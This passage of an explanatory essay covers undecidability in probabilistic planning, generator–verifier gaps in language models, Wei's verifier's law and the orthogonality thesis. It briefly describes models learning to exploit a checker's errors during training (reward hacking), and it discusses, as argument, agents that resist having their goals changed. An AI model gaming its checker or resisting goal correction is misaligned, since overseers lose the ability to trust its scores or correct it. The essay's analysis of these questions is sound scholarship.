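For the top halves of the two tiles, this gives 0.11 + 0.01 × 0.1212 = 0.111212. For the bottom halves, it gives 0.1112 + 0.0001 × 0.12, which is the same number.

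The second step is to find a formula that tests whether the top word v and the bottom word w are equal. Rote uses

10^(−2|v|)/99 − (0.v − 0.w)².

If the words are equal, the second term is zero and the result is tiny and positive. If they differ, the second term is larger than the first and the result is negative. For tile 1 alone, v is 11 and w is 1112, so the formula gives about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ − 1.44 × 10⁻⁶, which is negative.

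Expanding the square shows that the test needs (0.v)², (0.w)² and the product of 0.v and 0.w. Rote therefore gives each tile a 6 × 6 matrix that contains these three numbers along with 0.v, 0.w and 1. Multiplying the matrices of two tiles gives the matrix for the two tiles side by side, so the product for a whole row contains everything the test needs.

These matrices still have to be turned into probabilities. Rote transforms them so that every column adds up to 1, then adds a seventh state so that every row does too. Some entries are still negative, so Rote mixes 1% of each matrix with 99% of a matrix whose entries are all 1/7. This makes the result of the test 100 times smaller for each tile in the row but doesn't change its sign. After a similar adjustment to the starting probabilities, a row of tiles has an acceptance probability above 1/7 exactly when its top and bottom match. The empty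 row also passes the test, but Rote excludes it by using puzzles that have to start with a particular tile and building that tile into the starting probabilities. An algorithm for the threshold question would therefore solve the tile puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

With a different set of tiles, only the first tile has to vary from puzzle to puzzle. This tile affects only the starting probabilities, so the question is undecidable even for one fixed automaton with seven states and only the starting probabilities as input. The theorem and its proof use six symbols for this automaton, although Rote's abstract says five. Five symbols and six states are enough if each final state can have its own payoff between 0 and 1, and these payoffs are the input. An earlier survey, Rote (2024), *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, used a fixed automaton with 11 states. Volker Claus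 showed that the question is decidable for automata with two states, like the gate.

### Nearly certain success or nearly certain failure

In the two-tile example, the matching row's acceptance probability exceeds 1/7 by only about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. That difference is too small to matter to any courier, so the theorem might seem relevant only to someone who needs extreme precision.

But the problem is also undecidable when the difference is large. In 1989 Anne Condon and Richard Lipton published a proof based on the halting problem for simple machines with two counters. For any ε > 0, their construction produces automata for which either some word has an acceptance probability of at least 1 − ε, or every word has one of at most ε. No algorithm can always determine which is true. With ε = 0.01, a planner may be unable to find out whether the best plan is almost sure to work or almost sure to fail.

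Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj later found a way to turn small differences into large ones. Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and some word has an acceptance probability of 0.51. If we run the automaton on this word 116 times, it is about 100 times as likely to accept every time as to reject every time. A larger automaton can repeat such batches until all the runs in a batch accept or all reject, and succeed if they all accept. With longer batches, its chance of success gets as close to 1 as we like. If every word has an acceptance probability of at most 1/2, a batch is never more likely to accept every time than to reject every time. Rote shows that this method also works for other thresholds, and that it turns an automaton with d states into one with 2d + 3, so seven states become 17.

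### Total, average and discounted reward

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, applied these results to planning. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem with chance and no time limit, whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They also proved that the threshold question for POMDPs is undecidable for three ways of adding up rewards over an unlimited future:

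- the *total reward*, which is the plain sum,
- the *average reward* per step in the long run, and
- the *discounted reward*, which multiplies a reward t steps from now by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

This answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

For total and average reward, we add an action that ends the plan, like the courier's decision to drive. If the automaton is in an accepting state when the plan ends, the agent receives a reward of 1, once for total reward or at every step from then on for average reward. The expected total or average is then the word's acceptance probability. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea and points out that it doesn't work for discounted reward, because a discounted score also depends on when the agent succeeds.

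Madani and colleagues handled this with a "leaky" automaton, which *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as one that stops with a fixed probability at each step. A leak is equivalent to discounting. If the world has a 5% chance of ending after each step, a reward t steps from now is worth 0.95ᵗ times as much in expectation as the same reward now. The threshold question is undecidable for leaky automata too.

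In all three cases, the agent's goal is trivial to score and evaluating a finite plan takes only routine arithmetic, but no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists.

### Approximation with discounting

Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the rewards after the first N steps are worth at most

0.95ᴺ + 0.95ᴺ⁺¹ + 0.95ᴺ⁺² + … = 20 × 0.95ᴺ.

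For N = 149 this is about 0.0096, so a planner who ignores everything after 149 steps loses at most 0.01 points out of a maximum of 20. The remaining planning problem has a limited number of steps, so it is decidable.

Planning with a time limit may still take an impractical amount of computation. An agent that has two actions and observes nothing has 2¹⁴⁹ possible plans of 149 steps, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴. A computer that evaluated a billion plans per second would need about 2 × 10²⁸ years to try them all. If the agent also receives one of two signals at each step, writing down a single policy can take about 7 × 10⁴⁴ entries.

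The threshold question remains undecidable because the best score may exactly equal the threshold. Suppose the best 149-step plan scores 12.345. The best plan of any length then scores between 12.345 and 12.355, so the answer is yes for a threshold of 12.3 and no for a threshold of 12.4. For a threshold of 12.35, the planner has to look further ahead, and every 45 extra steps make the range about ten times narrower. This eventually gives an answer unless the best score is exactly 12.35, in which case the range always contains 12.35 and the planner never learns whether some plan does slightly better. The answer doesn't matter to an agent that is indifferent to differences of a hundredth of a point.

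Boutilier and colleagues appear to contradict this in their 1999 survey. They write that for discounted reward "finding optimal or near-optimal solutions to that problem is also undecidable", citing Madani, Condon and Hanks. But in the 2003 version of their work, Madani and colleagues claim that approximation is undecidable only for "undiscounted objective functions". The argument about the first 149 steps also works for any other discount factor below 1 and any other margin of error. So the survey is right that exact threshold questions are undecidable, but wrong about near-optimal plans. Latha and colleagues likewise report that an algorithm can approximate the best discounted score to any precision, but that whether this score exceeds a threshold is undecidable.

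Approximating the best total or average reward is also undecidable. With rewards of 0 and 1 as above, an algorithm that estimated the best score to within 0.4 could distinguish an automaton with a word that almost always succeeds from one in which every word almost always fails. No algorithm can do this in general, so there is also no general way to calculate how many steps ahead a planner must look to get such an estimate.

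Suppose the courier gets one point for driving through the gate. Without discounting there is no best plan, because pressing "open" once more always increases the chance of success a little. With γ = 0.95, each press also reduces the value of the point by 5%. Pressing "open" n times and then driving is worth 0.95ⁿ × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is highest at four presses, at about 0.76.

### Finite-state controllers

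A computer can evaluate some plans that run forever. One example is a *finite-state controller*, a finite set of nodes that stores everything the agent remembers. Each node specifies an action and, for each signal that may follow, the next node.

Take a controller with one node, which presses "open" at every step. Suppose the courier gets one point for every step at which the gate is already open, with γ = 0.95. Let x be the value of this controller when the gate is shut and y its value when the gate is open. Then

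y = 1 + 0.95y and x = 0.95 × (x/2 + y/2).

The first equation gives y = 20, and the second then gives x ≈ 18.1. Larger controllers need one such equation for each pair of node and state. A controller with 100 nodes in a world with ten states gives 1,000 equations, which an ordinary computer can solve in about a second.

Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, uses this in a method called policy iteration, which first appeared in 1998. The method alternates between two steps:

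1. **Evaluation.** Solve the equations to find the value of each node in each state.
2. **Improvement.** Look for better nodes, each made up of an action and a choice of existing nodes to move to. Add these nodes or use them to replace worse ones, and remove nodes that are no longer needed.

The first step takes little computation. The second can take exponential time because there are so many possible nodes. With four actions, five signals and 100 existing nodes, there are 4 × 100⁵, or 40 billion. The method doesn't have to list them all, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

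Hansen proves that each round of improvement makes a suboptimal controller at least as good for every belief about the state and better for some. After finitely many rounds, the controller is within any chosen distance of the best possible score. This doesn't conflict with the undecidability of the threshold question, because the method can stop when it is close enough. For some POMDPs, no finite-state controller is optimal, and the method would keep finding better ones forever if it didn't stop early.

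Hansen compared policy iteration with value iteration on nine small problems, which had about nine states on average. Value iteration is an older method that improves estimates of the values without evaluating a controller in between. In a problem about identifying aircraft, policy iteration took about three hours to get within one point of the best score, while value iteration took 76 hours. But both methods rely on the same improvement step, and Hansen found that even the fastest way of performing it was too slow for problems with more than ten or fifteen states, actions or signals. Computers are much faster now, but the computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the added speed helps only with somewhat larger problems.

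### Certainty is easier to check than probability

Some yes-or-no questions about POMDPs are decidable even without a time limit. For example, an algorithm can determine whether an automaton has a word with an acceptance probability of exactly 1. It only needs to track which states are possible, not how probable they are. An automaton with seven states has infinitely many possible probability distributions over those states but only 127 nonempty sets of them, so a computer can check which sets the automaton can reach. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the probability-1 question is PSPACE-complete, and that checking whether any word has an acceptance probability above zero takes only polynomial time.

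"Certain" is different from "as close to certain as you like". Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, illustrate this with an example that works like the gate. No plan gets the courier through with probability 1, but for any lower probability, some plan does better. They give these results for an agent that has to reach a target:

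| Question | Any policy | Policies with a fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Can it get as close to probability 1 as we like? | undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can it reach the target with probability at least λ? | undecidable | ETR-complete |

EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is in PSPACE.

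The answers also depend on the goal. A delivery robot might have to keep returning to its charger forever, or eventually reach a safe area and stay there. Chatterjee and colleagues report that for the first goal, an algorithm can decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1, but not whether some policy succeeds with a probability above zero. For the second goal, the reverse is true.

If the robot can have only finite memory, all four questions are decidable. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if any finite-memory policy works, then one with a limited number of memory states does. For a world with seven states, the limit for either goal is 2⁴², or about four trillion, so an algorithm doesn't have to consider larger memories. No such limit exists for questions about an exact probability, so they remain undecidable even when the memory has to be finite. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2014),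 in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, found a similar pattern for long-run averages. When each step earns between 0 and 1 points, it is decidable whether some finite-memory policy is certain to achieve an average of 1, but undecidable whether one is certain to achieve at least a given lower average. With infinite memory, even the first question is undecidable.

Fixing the size of the memory in advance makes the search decidable but usually still intractable. If the controller doesn't choose actions at random, there are only finitely many controllers of a given size. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) explains that finding a good enough one is in NP for discounted rewards, because a planner can guess a controller and evaluate it by solving linear equations. The problem is also NP-hard. *Nonapproximability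 Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) shows that the problem is NP-complete even for policies that always respond to the same signal with the same action, and that approximating the best score of such policies in polynomial time is possible only if P = NP.

Controllers that act at random can do better than deterministic ones with the same amount of memory. For example, a courier at the gate who can't remember earlier presses will never get through by always pressing "open", and will hit a shut gate by driving at once. Driving with probability 1% at each step, and otherwise pressing "open", gets the courier through with probability 0.99/1.01, or about 98%. Finding the best random controller is harder to classify, because there are infinitely many probabilities to choose from. Vlassis and colleagues prove that the threshold question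 for such controllers is NP-hard and in PSPACE. They also show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, such as √5 + √11 + √23, is at most a given whole number. Nobody has proved that even this simple-looking problem is in NP.

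## Do language models check answers better than they produce them?

Complexity results describe what any algorithm could do on a whole family of problems as the problems grow. Researchers who study language models ask the narrower question of whether a particular model, on a particular set of tasks and with a fixed amount of computation, checks answers better than it produces them. They call the difference between the two abilities the *generator–verifier gap*. They find it by measurement, not proof, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

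The gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them may not match what complexity theory would suggest. A model may be bad at checking Sudoku grids because it has had little practice, even though the check can be done in polynomial time. It may also be better at recognizing a capital city than at naming it, even though a computer with a table of countries could do both immediately.

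### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the measure while studying whether models can improve by learning from their own best answers. A model f answers each question many times, a checker g scores the answers, and the researchers keep those with high scores. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(the answers of f that g keeps) − J(all answers of f).

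Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its own answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the answers it keeps are right, compared with 40% of all its answers. The gap is 27 percentage points. A model that accepted every answer would have a gap of zero, even if 95 of its 100 answers were right and 95% of its verdicts were therefore correct.

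Song and colleagues collected 128 answers per question from models that are now old and had the models filter their own answers. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but three smaller models gained essentially nothing, even though checking such a grid takes only a few dozen comparisons, which complexity theorists would call trivial. The researchers also trained models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. After two or three rounds, the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy had almost disappeared.

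Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used a similar measure for 37 models and nine sets of tasks. Filtering helped more with 3-SAT, Sudoku and mathematics than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. It also helped less with matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product. But there is a shortcut for checking whether AB = C, which is to pick a random column v of zeros and ones and compare A(Bv) with Cv. For n × n matrices this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions reduce the chance of error to less than one in a million. This saves work only for large matrices, and only if the model uses the shortcut instead of recomputing the product. The measured gap therefore depends on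 the size of the problems tested and how the model checks answers.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family, because they tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models gain so little because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the answers from two other families.

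### Grading olympiad proofs step by step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers harder mathematics, using 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one, and 58% of the steps were right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

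The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the percentage of correct steps a checker accepts and the percentage of wrong steps it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%, and so does accepting everything. GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%, Claude Sonnet 4 71% and Llama 3.3 70B 54%. The weak checkers did badly because they marked almost every step as correct.

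To compare checking with solving, Pandit and colleagues had the three solvers grade their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the fraction of steps that a model labeled correctly was higher than the fraction it had got right. This is a less demanding test than it may seem. A model that marks every step as right labels exactly those steps correctly that it got right, so the two fractions are equal. In general,

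fraction labeled correctly − fraction solved correctly = (wrong steps rejected − right steps rejected) / all steps.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, six of them right, and the checker rejects two of the wrong steps and one of the right ones. It labels seven steps correctly, which is more than the six the solution got right, but it misses half of the mistakes. The result therefore shows that the models usually rejected more wrong steps than right ones, but not that they were reliable graders.

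Longer reasoning raised the open model gpt-oss-120B's grading score from 61 to 75, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes one-sided graders. Giving the smaller gpt-oss model up to 16 quick votes per step instead of one hardly helped. Grading instructions also matter. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 77% and 88% for newer models, but one set of instructions made models too ready to reject correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%.

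### Recognizing a round trip without finding one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip that visits every stop on a map exactly once and uses only the roads shown. Checking a proposed trip means confirming that a road joins each stop to the next. Deciding whether a map has such a trip is NP-complete.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of proposed trips, one valid and one invalid. The score of a trip y on a map x was

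r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model would produce the trip, π₀(y | x) is the same probability before training, and β is a positive constant. Since a trip's score rises with its probability, one might expect a model that learns to score valid trips highly to start producing them. But it didn't. On new maps, the model gave the valid trip the higher score in 99.3% of pairs, and yet it never produced a single valid trip, even for the maps it had trained on.

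This is possible because the score depends on how much a trip's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every valid trip at least δ above every invalid one while the total probability of valid trips grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 5, this factor is about 148. If valid trips had a total probability of 10⁻¹² before training, such a model would check perfectly but still need about seven billion attempts, on average, to produce a valid trip.

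The theorem applies to any task and doesn't assume that P ≠ NP. It shows that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. The experiment is a clear example of this, but a fairly easy test of checking, because the model only had to choose between two trips, exactly one of which was valid.

### Facts that models half know

Computation can't explain a gap between stating facts and checking them, because questions like "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" depend on the same piece of knowledge and neither takes any calculation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how such a gap arises. They trained eight open models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, with ten sentences for each fact. As training went on, they asked the models to state each fact, to confirm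 it, and to reject a false version of it.

The models learned to check the invented facts before they could state them. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, although it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the gap reopened because the models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, while their ability to check them declined slowly and leveled off.

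In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models then stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. None of the new sentences said that the old answer was wrong.

Commercial models go through similar stages, depending on how much people have written about an event. The researchers asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about closing share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When an event had very little coverage, the models could neither state nor check the facts. With somewhat more coverage, they could check the facts but not state them reliably, and with plenty of coverage they could do both. They did not reach this last stage for lottery numbers from any year.

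When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it confirmed the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. That averages to 84%, but guessing would give 50%. Rescaled so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect checking as 100%, its checking accuracy is 68%, which is still higher than the 50% it got when producing scores. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap between checking and producing.

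Song and colleagues found almost no gap between checking and producing answers on trivia. This is compatible with the result from Davidson and colleagues, who supplied the false answers themselves, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model tends to find its own mistakes plausible, so they are harder for it to reject. The gap may also be absent because a model has seen a fact either too rarely to recognize it or often enough to state it.

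### Evidence for the reverse pattern

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models can be better at producing answers than at understanding them. The experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, with tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarizing an article. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required picking the right answer from a list. At least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at picking on ten of the datasets, and both models did so on seven.

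The paradox compares models with people, so it can hold even when a model is slightly better at picking the right answer than at writing an acceptable one. For example, it would hold if a model wrote acceptable answers 90% of the time and picked the right answer 92% of the time, while people scored 85% and 97%.

In one result, GPT-4 does seem to produce answers better than it checks them. It always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle. People generally rated GPT-4's own summaries as correct. But the researchers had designed the subtle errors to be hard to spot, whereas GPT-4's own summaries could take any form.

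In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked for an input that would make each one fail. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded for about 9% of the programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. It hardly did better when it was also shown a correct program.

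However, this doesn't compare checking with solving on equal terms. A model may be able to tell that a program is wrong without finding an input that breaks it. Sinha and colleagues also favored programs that had passed many tests and dropped those that random inputs could break, so the 9% is for mistakes that were unusually hard to find.

Both studies used models far behind current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But better models' mistakes still seem harder to find. In the olympiad study, checkers most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers.

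*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models are better at judging a given answer than at listing all the acceptable answers, because they leave some out. Writing a test for other models' work also requires a model to produce something, so being good at judging answers may not help much.

### Picking, checking and producing

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, explain how three tasks are related:

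- *discrimination*, which means picking the right answer from a list that contains it,
- *verification*, which means judging whether a given answer is right, and
- *generation*, which means producing a right answer.

Anyone who can verify answers can also discriminate, or pick the right answer from a list, by judging each one. But someone who can discriminate can't necessarily verify, because the list itself may reveal the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions. It got 41% right on a test with ten options per question, where guessing would get 10%.

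If a question has only one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. This fails when there are many right answers, because the proposed answer may be right but different from the one produced. Having many right answers also makes it easier for anyone who can check answers to produce one, by guessing at random until a guess passes. Seven of the dispatcher's 16 timetables satisfy all five shops, so this takes 16/7 ≈ 2.3 guesses on average. If only one of 2¹⁰⁰ timetables worked, it would take about 10³⁰ guesses.

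Chandak and colleagues give non-isomorphic graphs as an example of a task where generation is easier than verification. Two road maps are isomorphic if renaming the junctions of one turns it into the other. Anyone can draw two maps that aren't isomorphic by giving them different numbers of roads. Chandak and colleagues claim that checking an arbitrary pair is NP-hard, but nobody has proved this, and most theorists doubt it. László Babai announced a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for the problem in 2015, and almost nobody expects an NP-hard problem to have one. The example still works in a weaker form. The producer can choose an easy pair, as with the program that prints "hello", but the checker has to handle any pair, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

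Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen models scored much higher on discrimination than on the other two tasks, where their scores were similar, on two sets of questions. This similarity depends partly on the scoring, because a model passed the verification test for a question only if it judged every option correctly. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass for only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the questions.

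A reference answer makes checking much easier. When DeepSeek v3 graded answers to hard mathematics problems without one, its agreement with the correct grades was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With one, it rose to 0.98.

### Verifier's law

Developers care about checking because they use it to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Training is easiest, according to Wei, when

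- everyone agrees on what a good solution is,
- checking a solution takes only seconds,
- a computer can check many solutions at once,
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution, and
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. This is weak evidence because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, so there are few of them to compare with.

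Factoring RSA-2048 has the first four properties but not the last. Every wrong pair of factors scores zero, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from its attempts. Averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, as Wei suggests, only helps if some attempts succeed. Factoring RSA-2048 isn't a counterexample to Wei's prediction, which is limited to solvable tasks.

The answer is less clear when no exact check exists. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that accurate checkers that use few resources and that a model can't learn to fool exist only in formal domains such as proofs, programs and games. An imperfect checker can still be useful. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of 4,096 candidates using a score that correlates 0.5 with true quality gives about half the improvement of a perfect checker, or about 1.8 standard deviations above average instead of 3.6. But the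 simulated errors are random. During training, a model can learn which errors the checker makes and exploit them, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its work falls.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested training without exact checks, using short fiction and answers to health questions. They first confirmed that two Qwen3 models could pick out their better stories. When a model wrote several stories and chose one, GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a typical one. This advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model.

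They then trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared two stories at a time by one criterion, and a story's score was the share of comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion. The newest received half of the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest equally.

A model trained with a fixed list of criteria soon stopped improving, even though its scores from the judge kept rising. It won only about 55–65% of comparisons with the original model. A model trained with changing criteria was still improving after 1,000 steps and eventually won about 74%. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Training with changing criteria also improved the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, by 14.6%.

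So training can work without an exact check, and even a judge no more capable than the original model can be good enough for a while. The failure of the fixed list still supports Wei's point that a score has to track quality closely. The experiment doesn't refute *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, because a model trained for longer might eventually exploit the changing criteria too. The 70.5% comes from comparing a small model's stories with its own earlier ones, so we can't infer from it how well such training would work for a model that already wrote well.

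### What a gap says about a goal

Whether a language model checks answers better or worse than it produces them depends on the task, the model and the conditions of the test. With the invented facts, the gap opened, closed and opened again as training continued, although the facts stayed the same. So, unlike the hardness of a family of problems, a generator–verifier gap isn't a property of the goal alone.

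These measurements also show only how often models succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, not which goals an agent could hold. Pythia-1B never produced a round trip, so it would be bad at pursuing that goal, but a simple search program could find such trips on small maps. Verifier's law is about how easily developers can train a skill, which leaves open whether they can instil a goal they can't check.

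## What "as tractable as the goal" means in the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is about all possible agents, including ones nobody has built. In its strong form, the thesis is that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. On Arbital, Yudkowsky summarizes this as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." An extremely hard goal therefore doesn't refute the thesis, as long as the difficulty comes from the goal and not from the agent that holds it.

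For Yudkowsky, a goal's own difficulty is the difficulty of working out which policies would lead to high-scoring outcomes. That is a difficulty of optimization, and evaluation matters only as far as finding a good policy requires it. Writing a program that halts is therefore a tractable goal, even though no algorithm can determine whether every program halts.

### Working for pay

The aliens who buy paperclips provide a way to separate the goal's difficulty from the agent's. For any utility function U, let pay(U) be the best expected score that people, or a superintelligent version of them, could reach if aliens paid them enormous sums for high scores. Let want(U) be the best that an agent with the same resources could reach if it wanted high scores for their own sake. The strong form then amounts to the claim that

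want(U) ≥ pay(U) for every U.

The money only supplies a motive. It doesn't matter whether the aliens could check the result, as long as the people are trying to earn the reward.

A courier who works for wages and one who loves seeing parcels delivered both need a route that gets the van home by five, and the same route is best for both. The paid courier also has to decide what to do with the money, so the unpaid courier's problem should be no harder. Yudkowsky adds that people who were paid for paperclips wouldn't forget to grow and eat food, because they would need it to keep making paperclips. An unpaid paperclip maximizer would look after its machinery for the same reason.

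An agent that values resources for their own sake might still be better at acquiring them than one that only needs them for paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies that every competent agent already plans in long chains. To make more paperclips, an agent needs matter, so it explores space, so it builds probes, so it lays rails for a cart of titanium, so it moves a lever. Nearly all the thinking goes into problems such as how to build a probe, which are much the same whether the agent ultimately wants paperclips or resources. Some goals might require about 5% more computation, perhaps because the agent has to make sure that none of its own computations are sentient, but a competent agent could do the extra computation.

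This is convincing for external actions, since rails and probes work the same way whoever builds them, but less so for the agent's own mind, which might not work equally well with every goal.

### Difficulties in keeping the goal

Yudkowsky deliberately excludes two questions from the goal's difficulty: how an agent can ensure it keeps pursuing U, and what kind of successor would want to pursue U. If these questions turned out to be especially hard for every goal except kindness to all sapient life, he would count that against the thesis.

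To see why, suppose every paperclip maximizer turned into a philanthropist once it became clever enough. A defender of the thesis who treated "remain a paperclip maximizer" as part of the task could say that paperclips had proved to be an intractable goal and the thesis was still true. The same excuse would work for any failure, so the thesis would be true by definition. Yudkowsky wants it to be a factual claim that could be false.

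The comparison with paid agents would reveal such a difficulty. A philanthropist who made paperclips to raise money for good causes could leave the work to philanthropic successors, who would also want the money. If only philanthropists were stable successors, an unpaid paperclip maximizer would have nobody to leave the work to, and want(U) would be lower than pay(U).

One reason to expect no such difficulty is that agents have a motive to keep their goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the murders. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to become a philanthropist, because it would then make fewer paperclips. A commenter on Arbital objects that this shows only that agents would try to preserve their goals, not that they could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. The objection is sound, because an agent could want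 to keep its goals as it became more powerful and still be unable to.

### The hash of the universe

Yudkowsky's main example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitized representation of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard algorithm that turns a file into a string of 512 binary digits, called its hash. Changing a single digit of the file changes about half the digits of the hash, in a way that looks random. A hash of 0 is one whose digits are all zeros.

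Outcome evaluation is easy here. The algorithm processes the data in blocks of 1,024 digits, so its running time is proportional to the length of the data, and a laptop can hash a gigabyte in a few seconds. A full description of the universe would be vastly longer, but outcome evaluation starts with that description already in hand, and hashing it takes little more computation than reading it.

But nobody could obtain that description. Measuring an unknown quantum state reveals only part of it and generally disturbs the rest. Any computer is also a small part of the universe, so its memory can't have a different setting for every state the universe might be in. An almost complete description would be useless, because one wrong digit gives an unrelated hash. By contrast, someone who miscounts paperclips by 1% still has a good idea of how well they are doing.

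The lack of data also makes plans impossible to evaluate. An agent would have to predict exactly what each action does to every particle, including those in its own computer.

We can remove these problems by changing the goal to "make the SHA-512 hash of some file on this laptop equal 0". The agent now has all the data and complete control over the file, and there is nothing to predict. But nobody knows a method much better than trying one file after another. Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵¹², so success takes about 2⁵¹², or 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, tries on average. At a billion billion tries per second, that is more than 10¹²⁸ years. Near misses don't help. Finding a file whose hash starts with 20 zero bits takes about a million tries, but it gives no clue about how to get a 21st.

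A suitable file almost certainly exists, but finding one is hard in practice. No one has proved that it must be hard, and someone may yet find a shortcut. SHA-512 has no complexity class because it is a single function with a fixed output length.

Yudkowsky's example is therefore easy to score but hard to achieve, because information is missing and the search is hard. Other goals are hard for only one of these reasons. The laptop version is purely a search problem. "Say correctly whether the number of atoms in the Sun is even" requires no search, because there are only two answers, but nobody has the information to do better than guess.

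For the original goal, pay(U) and want(U) are both practically zero. An agent that tried hard to achieve it would do no better than one that did nothing. If someone had hashed the state of the universe a billion times a second since the Big Bang, the chance that any hash would have been 0 is about 3 × 10⁻¹²⁸.

### Apples that are both even and odd in number

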